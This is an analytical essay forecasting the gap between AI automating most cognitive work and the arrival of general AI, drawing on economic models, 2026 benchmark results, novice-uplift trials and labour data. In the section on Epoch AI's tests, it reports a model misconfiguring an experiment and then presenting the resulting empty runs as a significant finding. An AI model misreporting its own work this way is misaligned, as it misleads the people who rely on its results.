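Another argument for a short lag is that AI research is itself cognitive work. By the time AI can do most cognitive work, it can probably do much of the research needed to reach general AI, so the last stretch should be faster than any before it. Davidson's model, for example, estimates the time between AI that could do half of all tasks and AI that could do all of them, whether or not as a single system. Help from AI shortens that time from 7.5 years to about two.

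Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, doesn't expect a researcher's job to be much easier to automate than remote work in general, because it contains many messy details besides writing code and interpreting results. He also thinks that AI research depends on experiments and data as well as thought. If a company had a million automated researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers would soon be waiting for results. Many important software improvements also seem to work only on large systems, so they might stop coming if computing power stopped growing. Erdil admits that these arguments aren't very strong. He gives about a 10% chance that, within the following ten years, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for several months while the stock of chips no more than doubles.

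Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is about 20 years away, but he expects progress to speed up once AI has automated much of the economy, because the extra output will pay for more chips and data. This speed-up would come around the start of the lag or during it, so the lag could start late and still be short.

Erdil's extrapolation of revenue also shows how a slowdown affects the lag. He estimates that the world's remote workers earn about $20 trillion a year, and treats this as the revenue at which AI has automated all their work. Spending on Nvidia's AI chips, which he uses to measure the industry, was about $100 billion in 2024 and has to double about 7.6 times to reach $20 trillion. If half the revenue corresponds to half the work, the last doubling takes AI from automating half of remote work to automating all of it.

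- **Constant growth:** every doubling takes about a year, so the last one takes up 13% of the wait.
- **Slowing growth:** in the forecast Erdil finds most plausible, the growth rate falls by around 30% with each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and the last takes up about 32% of the wait, or roughly six years out of 20.

Ngo requires the lag to take up at least a quarter of the wait for general AI. Counting from 2024, it does so if growth slows, but not if growth stays constant. If automation speeds up the economy during the last doubling, as Erdil expects, the lag's share could fall below a quarter again.

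Patel has a different objection to the idea that automated researchers will quickly build general AI. He thinks the main missing ability is learning from experience. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he finds it very implausible that AI without a child's basic learning abilities will solve a problem that has defeated human researchers for most of a century. He adds that AI companies spend money teaching models to make slides, which would be pointless if they were about to have AI that could learn such things by itself. He expects early versions of learning from experience soon but thinks reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

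This argument is weaker than it sounds, because researchers can build systems with abilities they lack themselves. Engineers who can't fly design aircraft. AI might find a better learning method by running a huge number of experiments, provided people or other programs could tell when one had worked. The cost of those experiments, which Erdil raises, is a more serious obstacle.

### Whether the last tasks can be automated at all

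Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the possibility that the last tasks are never automated. They divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs for each one. In their model, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially over time. General AI arrives when machines can do all the tasks people can.

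Everything then depends on the most complex tasks. If there is a maximum complexity, the rising level passes it on a definite date and general AI arrives. If there is none, machines do an ever larger share of tasks but never all of them. Korinek and Suh simulate both cases, along with a mixed one:

- In two scenarios with a maximum, AI automates everything within 20 years or within five.
- In a business-as-usual scenario without one, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year for ever.
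- In the mixed scenario, AI automates a large share of tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder ones remains.

When the unautomated share shrinks at a constant rate, the time to get from half of all tasks to a share *x* is

ln(0.5 / (1 − *x*)) / rate

The next table applies this to their rate of 1% a year and to a much faster, invented rate of 30%.

| Share of tasks that counts as general AI | Lag at 1% a year | Lag at 30% a year |
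|---|---|---|
| 90% | 161 years | 5.4 years |
| 95% | 230 years | 7.7 years |
| 99% | 391 years | 13 years |
| 100% | never ends | never ends |

Faster progress shortens every lag except the last, so a forecaster who thinks task complexity has no maximum should decide what "nearly all" means before considering the pace of progress.

Human brains have limited computing power, so no task that a person can do should need unlimited computation. This argument for a maximum seems fairly convincing, although it gives no date. One reason Korinek and Suh give for an endless tail is that society may refuse to hand over some jobs, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. That work would still be automatable, so a refusal would keep the lag from ending only if AI must do all the work in practice to count as general.

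Korinek and Suh's small tasks also avoid the problem of new jobs. When people began to write prompts for language models, a database of occupations gained a task, but Korinek and Suh see this as only a new combination of old tasks, such as deciding what you want, typing, reading and evaluating. If they are right, the list of tasks never has to grow. But nobody has such a list. Even a standard task like teaching economics contains dozens of these smaller tasks, from preparing slides to noticing that a student looks confused.

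Some effects that people associate with general AI could arrive well before it. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years, when people are still needed for some tasks but too few to keep labour scarce. In the mixed scenario, wages also collapse early, then start to recover around the ninth year as the economy builds enough machines to make the remaining human work valuable again. General AI never arrives in that scenario, so a long lag does not mean that workers' wages are safe.

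### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes an economy whose output is held back by certain tasks, called weak links, just as a bakery with unlimited flour can bake only as many loaves as its oven holds. How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

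Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti estimate that people's cognitive work accounts for about a third of the economy. Their preferred value of σ is 0.3.

| σ | Output if *s* is one third | Output if *s* is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times as large | 3.6 times as large |
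| 0.5 | 1.5 times as large | 20 times as large |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times as large | 8,000 times as large |

With their value of σ, perfect and unlimited AI for all cognitive work would raise output by less than 20%. They also simulate gradual automation. If AI continues past trends across American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than under steady growth. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and explodes before 2060, but only if machines eventually do every essential task.

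These results suggest that general AI might not transform the economy by itself, but they give no reason to expect a long lag before it arrives. AI that does all cognitive work without limit would already count as general by most definitions, even if output rose by less than a fifth. The weak links that hold output down in the calculation are mostly physical.

Weak links lengthen the lag if they slow research. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, research uses the same kind of output as everything else, so bottlenecks in the economy also delay the ideas that would automate the remaining tasks. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI takes over all of research except such decisions, progress may speed up only a little until AI can make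 those too.

The start and end events behind the simulations are also unusual. Jones and Tonetti count physical as well as cognitive tasks, and treat a task as automated once it is cheaper to use a machine. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950, 55% in 1975 and 81% in 2023. By this measure, the start event came by 1975 and the lag has already lasted about half a century. They used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks had been automated and when, a step they themselves call "heroic".

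Critics mostly object that the model leaves out what is new about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that each new idea in the model improves productivity at all tasks, whereas companies have a strong incentive to direct research at the bottlenecks. The model also can't represent AI that improves AI, since it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. And if AI systems can act as digital workers, companies can add as many as they can afford, which would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. Coey acknowledges that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them. Another reply, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, based on automation coming earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider possible.

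The last steps of a job may also be easier to hand over to AI than the weak-links model implies. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that a firm may give AI a step that a person does better if AI already does the steps on either side. Suppose a person does the middle step of a job for $10 and AI does it for $13, including the cost of its extra mistakes. If it costs $2 to pass the work to a person and $2 to pass it back, using AI saves the firm $1. Firms could therefore automate whole jobs before AI is as good as people at every part of them. That would bring forward the date when AI does most work in practice, but not the arrival of general AI, so the lag would be longer.

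People may also keep working long after general AI exists. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some essential tasks are physical and very expensive to automate. If computing power is limited, a high but finite cost is enough to keep people in those jobs. If computing power grows without limit, people keep working only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. AI could therefore do all cognitive work while people still had jobs, so continued employment by itself doesn't show that general AI has yet to arrive.

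### General AI before most work is automated

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", think people and organisations will take decades to adopt it. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that the arrival of general AI wouldn't shock the economy, because AI has an economic impact only when people put it to use. In slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI will have transformative effects "over decades".

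This argument implies a negative lag only if the lag starts when AI does most cognitive work in practice and ends as soon as a general system exists. General AI also has to arrive before the decades of adoption are over, which Kapoor and Narayanan don't need to assume. Suppose most cognitive work becomes automatable in 2029, a general system exists in 2031 and AI first does most cognitive work in 2050. The lag is minus 19 years if measured from actual use, but plus two years if measured from when the work became automatable. Someone can therefore accept everything Kapoor and Narayanan say about adoption and still agree with Ngo, who asked when services *can* replace people.

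*AGI is not a milestone* points out that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare that a system is general AI, since this could attract customers and support their valuations. A forecaster who dated general AI by such an announcement might get a negative lag just because the company made it too early.

Patel thinks blaming slow adoption is mostly an excuse. In an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he says big companies have kept their old ways of working because it is hard to get normal human-like labour from language models, not because their managers are stodgy. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for his own podcast, which had no large bureaucracy to slow him down.

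In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel borrows an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants are useful almost as soon as they join a new firm, so AI with the same abilities should be too. Patel thinks it would be even easier for AI, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could run more copies of an AI that had proved itself without risking a bad hire. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total, so he expects firms would spend trillions on AI that could really replace them. In December 2025 firms were spending nowhere near that, and he took this as evidence that the models lacked the necessary abilities.

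If Patel is right, both events would come at around the same time, even if the start event requires actual use. A large negative lag would be unlikely because firms would quickly adopt general AI once it existed. A long positive lag would also be unlikely because AI without general ability couldn't replace most workers.

His comparison with immigrants has limits. Even a highly skilled surgeon who moves to another country often waits years for a licence, and an AI surgeon would probably wait longer. Firms also hire immigrants into jobs that already exist, with a manager and colleagues who know how to work with a person. Replacing most of the staff with AI means redesigning the jobs, and somebody has to be responsible when things go wrong. The comparison also applies only to AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A narrow service that drafts contracts can't ask a colleague where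 the files are, so firms may take years to adapt to it even if its drafts are excellent.

Patel's definition also settles part of the dispute in advance. If general AI must be able to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, a model that firms struggle to use will tend not to qualify, whatever the reason. He defends changing the definition as people learn more about what jobs require. In 2020, he says, he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3, released in 2025, could automate half of knowledge work. Changing the definition may be reasonable for someone trying to understand intelligence, but a forecaster who redefines general AI each time AI turns out less useful than expected will never observe it arriving before automation.

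New firms offer a better way to tell slow adoption from missing abilities, because they have no old software or habits to replace and can design every job around AI. If AI can already do most of an accountant's work and only inertia keeps established firms from using it, start-ups with very few accountants should be taking their clients. If start-ups in lightly regulated fields hire about as many people as established firms for the same amount of work, the AI probably can't do that work yet.

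## What the evidence of 2026 shows about each test

By December 2026, AI could do most cognitive work by some of the standards in use and less than half of it by others. The evidence covers how much time AI saves skilled people, how often it finishes work unaided, how well untrained people do with its help, and whether firms have changed how many people they employ.

### How much faster coders work

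Ngo's speed condition requires a skilled person to finish a task in under a quarter of the time it used to take. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding 4 times as fast. Even if they were right, coding would take exactly a quarter of the old time and just miss the condition. The estimate is also a geometric mean, so many of the staff could have reported much smaller speedups. For example, the mean would still be 4 if half had answered 2 and half had answered 8.

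METR's study, whose figures came out in February, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which saves between 4% and 17% of the time. Several things explain the difference:

- **Impressions against measurements.** Anthropic asked people how much AI helped, while METR timed tasks with and without it. In an earlier METR experiment, published in July 2025, experienced developers thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, about 1.5, their true speed-up was about 2.7.
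- **Who took part.** Developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to join a study that sometimes made them work without it. METR therefore thinks its own figures are too low.
- **Better models.** Seven months before the April survey, Anthropic's staff had put the speed-up at 1.25, close to the top of METR's range. Part of the later jump came from Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model that Anthropic had not released to the general public. Ngo counts only publicly accessible services.

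Even if AI really made coding four times as fast, the job of "engineer" would not be automatable. If coding takes up half of an engineer's hours, the whole job still takes 62.5% of the old time. Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate was that AI made all the labour in AI research 1.7 times as productive, which means the same work takes 59% of the old time. That is consistent with a fourfold speed-up in coding if coding makes up about 55% of the labour and AI speeds up nothing else. Many engineers, such as those who inspect bridges, spend far less of their time on code.

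### Whole projects without help

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can finish paid work by itself. It uses 240 projects, most of them from people who had done the work on the freelancing website Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the work a professional delivered. The projects include architectural plans, product designs, animations, games and data analysis. They took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. The means were 28.9 hours and $632.60.

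Three human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide each case by majority, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The AI succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

The best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, or about six of them. It usually failed by a wide margin. Scale Labs found that over a third of failed projects had incomplete results, such as videos that ended early, and almost half had amateurish work. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the newest figures, which come from Anthropic's own comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, or about 99 projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra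 completed about 21% each.

This is still less than half. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so the true rate would probably lie between 35% and 48%. They aren't quite a random sample, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to clients, work whose results take months to judge, and work their judges couldn't easily view, such as back-end programming. The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

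Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from giving the AI more help. The first agents had $30 to spend on each project. By July, the Center for AI Safety was allowing $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised the work until it met a set standard. The newer set-up better shows what AI can do, but it makes the two scores hard to compare. The larger budget also matters for any test that includes price, since $150 is three quarters of what a client paid for the median project.

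The index comes unusually close to Cotra's thought experiment about people disappearing from a sector. If every freelancer who does this kind of work vanished, Fable 5.2 could deliver about 41% of the projects, so output would fall by about 59%. This sector has therefore passed adequacy, but the lag has not started for a forecaster who dates it from the point when removing the people would reduce output by less than half. The comparison overstates what the AI could do alone, because human clients would still have to find the acceptable 41%.

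A completion rate can also be used to estimate speed. Suppose a freelancer lets the AI try every project first and spends 5% of her old hours checking the results. If rejected work is useless, she has to redo 58.7% of the projects herself and needs about 64% of her old time. If rejected work saves her half the effort of redoing a project, she needs about 34%. Even in the second case, the AI would have to complete more than 60% of the projects for her to meet Ngo's speed condition.

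These scores depend on human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people had given it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model in the right software to notice the mismatch, and AI agents do that kind of work poorly.

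In the July results, the AIs did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some digital art or coding projects in minutes but failed at jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. Defining general AI by how long the tasks it can do take people therefore fits this kind of work poorly.

### Self-contained office tasks

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, gives a much higher figure. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output, including lawyers, accountants and mechanical engineers. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the AI succeeds if they judge its work to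 be at least as good.

The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI gave no result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

Before the July results, the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was 4.17%. So in the spring of 2026, AI matched professionals more than 80% of the time on one test of real work and about 4% of the time on another.

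The kind of work explains much of this difference. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, whereas many freelance projects need a working 3D model or a finished video. GDPval also supplies all the information each task needs. Mazeika and colleagues accept that AI is near human level on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, but argue that this shows how much AI can help people, not how often it can replace them on a whole project. An expert can also prefer the AI's legal brief to a colleague's while considering neither good enough to send to a judge.

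The index probably understates AI's ability to do the jobs in Ngo's claim, because accountants and venture capitalists don't make animations and their written work is more like the tasks in GDPval. But a lawyer also has to find out what the client wants, decide what matters and notice what is missing, and in GDPval people do all of that before the AI starts.

### Ordinary work at a research organisation

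Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls building complex benchmarks such as GDPval a "fundamentally flawed" way to predict job automation. Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI his own tasks instead. It failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

His colleagues turned this into a regular test. They gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's daily work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standard they apply to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

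Some of the mistakes were substantive. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which someone without research experience might well have believed. Fixing such an error takes a person who can recognise it, so meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean saving 65% of the time.

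Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard. OpenAI, however, promises "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Epoch's result is slightly too harsh for dating the start event. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Anyone measuring the lag should keep such tasks in the test and count them as passed.

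*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark that includes law, finance, trading, biology and software engineering, gives an even lower score of 12% for the best model in early November. By the end of the month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it described the model as bad at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the most capable AI to be worth its price, and they wanted tasks that separate the best models. The 12% is therefore useful for ranking models but doesn't estimate how much legal or financial work AI can do.

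### Untrained people with AI

Ngo's other condition is that someone with little training can use the service to do the job about as quickly as a specialist. Trials in medicine and biology have come close to testing this, with mixed results.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 people in Britain on descriptions of medical problems. The volunteers had to name a likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but volunteers using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than those who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Some volunteers left out important symptoms when describing the problem to the model, and others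 didn't follow its good advice.

This weakens the idea that if an AI can do a job alone, a novice using it can do the job too, because the novice has to know what to tell the AI. The models in the trial, including GPT-4o, are now far out of date, and newer ones may ask better questions.

The results in biology are more favorable to Ngo's condition, at least for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts who could use the internet but not AI also answered four of the question sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Here too, the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

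The advantage disappeared in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of practical tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance, but neither group came close to doing a specialist's job.

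*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) compared law students working with and without AI. The trial included no practising lawyers, so it is better evidence about speed. Productivity rose by 34% to 140%, depending on the task and the tool. The largest gain cuts the time to about 42% of what the work takes without AI, but Ngo's line would need a gain of more than 300%. The tools are now old, and the tasks were all desk work.

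### Jobs and hiring

If AI were already doing most cognitive work, it should have affected employment. The clearest effect so far is on young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but did not find a similar gap across the workforce.

A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, mostly because firms held back on hiring rather than because they dismissed people. The report treats AI as only one possible cause. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would equal less than 2.5% of the country's white-collar workforce, which is well over 60 million people.

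Canadian data give some reason to doubt that AI caused all of the decline in hiring of young people. According to a November 2026 Head Topics article, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young people were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, was holding back hiring.

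None of these figures measures the share of work that AI does. Firms can use AI to take on more clients instead of cutting staff, and hiring can just as easily fall because managers expect AI to be useful later. Usage records are more direct evidence, and they also suggest a low share. In Anthropic's data on Claude, 7.6% of matched tasks score above zero, which is far too few for AI to be doing most cognitive work, even allowing for other companies' products.

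### Ngo's ten jobs

Ngo's test covers only publicly available services, so it includes Fable 5.2, which is available to all users (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, doesn't count because only approved organisations can use it. The table scores each job on the evidence above. "Fails" means that the best available measurement falls short of the condition, and "untested" means that none of the evidence measures the condition for that job.

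| Job | Speed: under a quarter of the time | Training: a novice matches a specialist | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Fails with older models | Untested | Law students' best gain left 42% of the time. |
| Doctor | Untested | Fails with older models | Volunteers with AI did no better than those without. |
| Speechwriter | Untested | Untested | GDPval results suggest AI writes well, but nobody timed speeches. |
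| Chief executive | Untested | Untested | The job has no standard unit of work to time. |
| Engineer | Fails | Untested | Coding is at or below a speed-up of 4, and the whole job is slower. |
| Scientist | Fails in AI research | Mixed | AI research labour is about 1.7 times as productive. Novices beat experts on some computer tasks but struggled in the laboratory. |
| Accountant | Untested | Untested | GDPval covers the job but measures quality, not time saved. |
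| Trader | Untested | Untested | GDPx includes trading but doesn't time people. |
| Consultant | Untested | Untested | The nearest evidence is Epoch's research tasks, where no model met the standard. |
| Venture capitalist | Untested | Untested | The quality of an investment takes years to show. |

Ngo requires eight jobs to pass, and none has a confirmed pass. But no job has clearly failed both conditions with current models either, so the table doesn't rule out eight passes. That many would be surprising, because AI would have to save more than three quarters of the time in jobs that involve a lot of contact with people, such as consulting and running a company. Even the estimate by Anthropic's staff for coding falls just short of that. Mollick (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is "just one task among many" in most jobs.

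The speechwriter is the most likely to pass first, because the product is a text, the client can judge it in minutes, and an experienced writer can fix a weak draft quickly. Timing 20 speechwriters with and without Fable 5.2 would be cheap, as would similar trials with accountants and consultants. These trials would help date the start event more than another benchmark of AI working alone would.

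### From one test to the next

The verdict on whether AI can do most cognitive work goes from yes to no as the test demands more of the AI.

| Test | Newest figure | Has the start event happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure with full credit for added software | Up to 49% of all American workers had most of their tasks exposed in 2023 | Yes, since cognitive jobs are more exposed than others |
| Mertens and colleagues: would a manager accept the output without edits? | 60% of outputs across 41 models | Yes, for text tasks suited to AI |
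| GDPval: is the work as good as a professional's? | 83% in March 2026 | Yes, for self-contained tasks |
| Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the whole project? | 41.3% in November 2026 | Not quite |
| Ngo: do eight of the ten jobs pass? | No confirmed passes | Probably not |
| Epoch AI: does the work meet the standard for employees? | No model in November 2026 | No |
| Is AI doing most of the work in practice? | 7.6% of matched tasks above zero in Claude's data | No |

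Of the tests not yet met, the Remote Labor Index is the closest to being met. A completion rate can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, so it is safer to extrapolate the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. These rose from 0.026 in October 2025 to 0.70 in November 2026. At that pace, the best model would complete half of the projects by about the end of December 2026 and 95% of them by about November 2027. The real dates could be later, because larger budgets and better software produced some of the past rise. A forecaster who uses this test may have to date the start event to within a few months of now, while one who uses GDPval would already have dated it to 2025.

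## How the choice of measure changes the conclusion

Three invented futures show how the same events can make a claim about the lag true by one measure and false by another. Dates refer to the start of the year unless stated otherwise. One test requires a lag of at least three years. The other, Ngo's, requires most jobs to become automatable within the first 75% of the wait for general AI.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
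|---|---|---|---|
| Most cognitive work becomes automatable | mid-2027 | 2045 | 2030 |
| General AI arrives | 2029 | 2050 | 2040 |
| Lag (at least 3 years to pass) | 1.5 years, fails | 5 years, passes | 10 years, passes |
| Point in the wait when work becomes automatable, counting from 2019 | 85%, fails | 84%, fails | 52%, passes |
| The same, counting from 2027 | 25%, passes | 78%, fails | 23%, passes |
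| Lag if AI takes another 12 years to do the work in practice | −10.5 years | −7 years | −2 years |

Counting from 2019, Futures 1 and 2 look almost identical, though the lag is 18 months in Future 1 and five years in Future 2. Counting from 2027, Future 1 passes Ngo's test and Future 2 fails. To pass, the whole wait can be at most four times the lag, so Future 1 passes only if the count begins in 2023 or later, and Future 2 only if it begins in 2030 or later.

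*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes a similar problem with temperature. Something at 2°C isn't twice as hot as something at 1°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. Ratios of temperatures make sense on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. A wait for general AI measured from 2019 or 2027 also has an arbitrary zero. The lag has a true zero, when both events happen on the same day, so it makes sense to call one lag twice as long as another.

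Future 3 passes every test unless the lag is measured from the date when AI is actually doing most cognitive work. If firms and regulators take 12 years to put AI to work, that date is 2042, two years after general AI arrives. But if general AI also took 12 years to spread, it would be in wide use in 2052, and the lag between the two dates of wide use would again be ten years.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society changes measurably. They point out that a researcher who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The delay between stages is hard to predict. Productivity gains across American manufacturing appeared two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

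Which conclusion to use depends on its purpose. Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 war games in which players recommended very different policies depending on how they defined general AI and how much warning they expected.

### Preparing defences and laws

Someone who has to pass a law or build a defence needs to know the lag in years. Suppose a government needs three years to write a safety law and set up an agency to enforce it. In Future 1, an adviser could truthfully report that most work will become automatable when only a quarter of the time between 2027 and general AI has passed. The minister might conclude that there will be plenty of time afterwards, but general AI arrives 18 months later, which is half the time the government needs.

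The fraction can also mislead in the other direction. Future 2 fails Ngo's test from either reference date, so a minister who relied on the test might give up on using the lag to prepare, even though five years would be enough for the law, with two years to spare.

Waiting until AI does most work in practice would be even worse, because in Future 3 the government would start in 2042, after general AI had arrived. Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should respond mainly to what AI can do, because a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists. They suggest planners who expect a long wait should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

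They are wary of having such thresholds trigger a response automatically, since AI has already passed several that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. A government that needs three years to prepare should probably start before the lag begins, especially since it may be able to use superhuman services to prepare for only part of the lag.

### Testing Drexler's model

Measuring the lag in years can favor the wrong side in a test of Drexler's model. Suppose a supporter expects general AI in 2031, with the lag taking up 30% of the wait from 2027. A critic expects services and general agents to arrive close together, with a lag of only 5% of the wait, but she doesn't expect general AI until 2070. The supporter therefore forecasts a lag of 1.2 years, and the critic forecasts about 2.2 years. If the lag turned out to be two years, the critic's forecast would be closer because of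 her later timeline, even though a lag longer than the supporter predicted is hardly evidence against services coming first.

Comparing 30% with 5% brings out what they disagree about, as long as both expect the lag to grow with the wait.

Measuring the lag in points on an index of AI ability would avoid the need for dates, but Lewis argues that no existing index has equal intervals, so a ten-point gain near the bottom may represent more or less progress than one near the top. The scores are still useful mostly for ranking, since a model with a higher score is probably better. Order alone is a weak test here, because a critic who expects AI services to come first by only a month would pass it too.

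The two sides should also write down why they expect different results. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about how suddenly AI will improve, once bet on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the bet seemed nearly settled, a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* admitted losing track of the models of AI progress behind the disagreement. The same could easily happen with a bet on the lag if nobody records how a two-year lag should change opinions about Drexler's view.

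### Planning for workers

Labour policy should depend on when AI does the work in practice. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do their tasks better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, and that there is a shortage. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis.

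Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Demand also rose, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Their specialist training usually takes five or six years, so a country that had stopped training radiologists, as Hinton advised, and resumed in 2026 would get no new ones until about 2031.

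Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (2026) gives another example of this mistake. A well-known study estimated that firms could move about a quarter of American jobs abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs were still growing at a healthy rate. For AI, the theoretical ratings cover 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, while actual use of Claude covers 33%. A planner who started retraining programmers because of the 94% figure could be years too early, and might be preparing them for jobs that AI takes over first.

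A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 depends on observed effects instead. It would allow unemployment benefits to last 52 weeks, rather than the current standard of up to 26, once unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Anthropic calculates that laying off the tenth of workers most exposed to AI would raise American unemployment from 4% to 13%. By the same arithmetic, about one worker in 20 would have to lose a job to AI and not find another before the longer benefits began.

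Even this trigger could miss some of the harm. Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this drop is barely statistically significant. Graduates who can't find a job may stay in education or stop looking for work, and then they don't count as unemployed.

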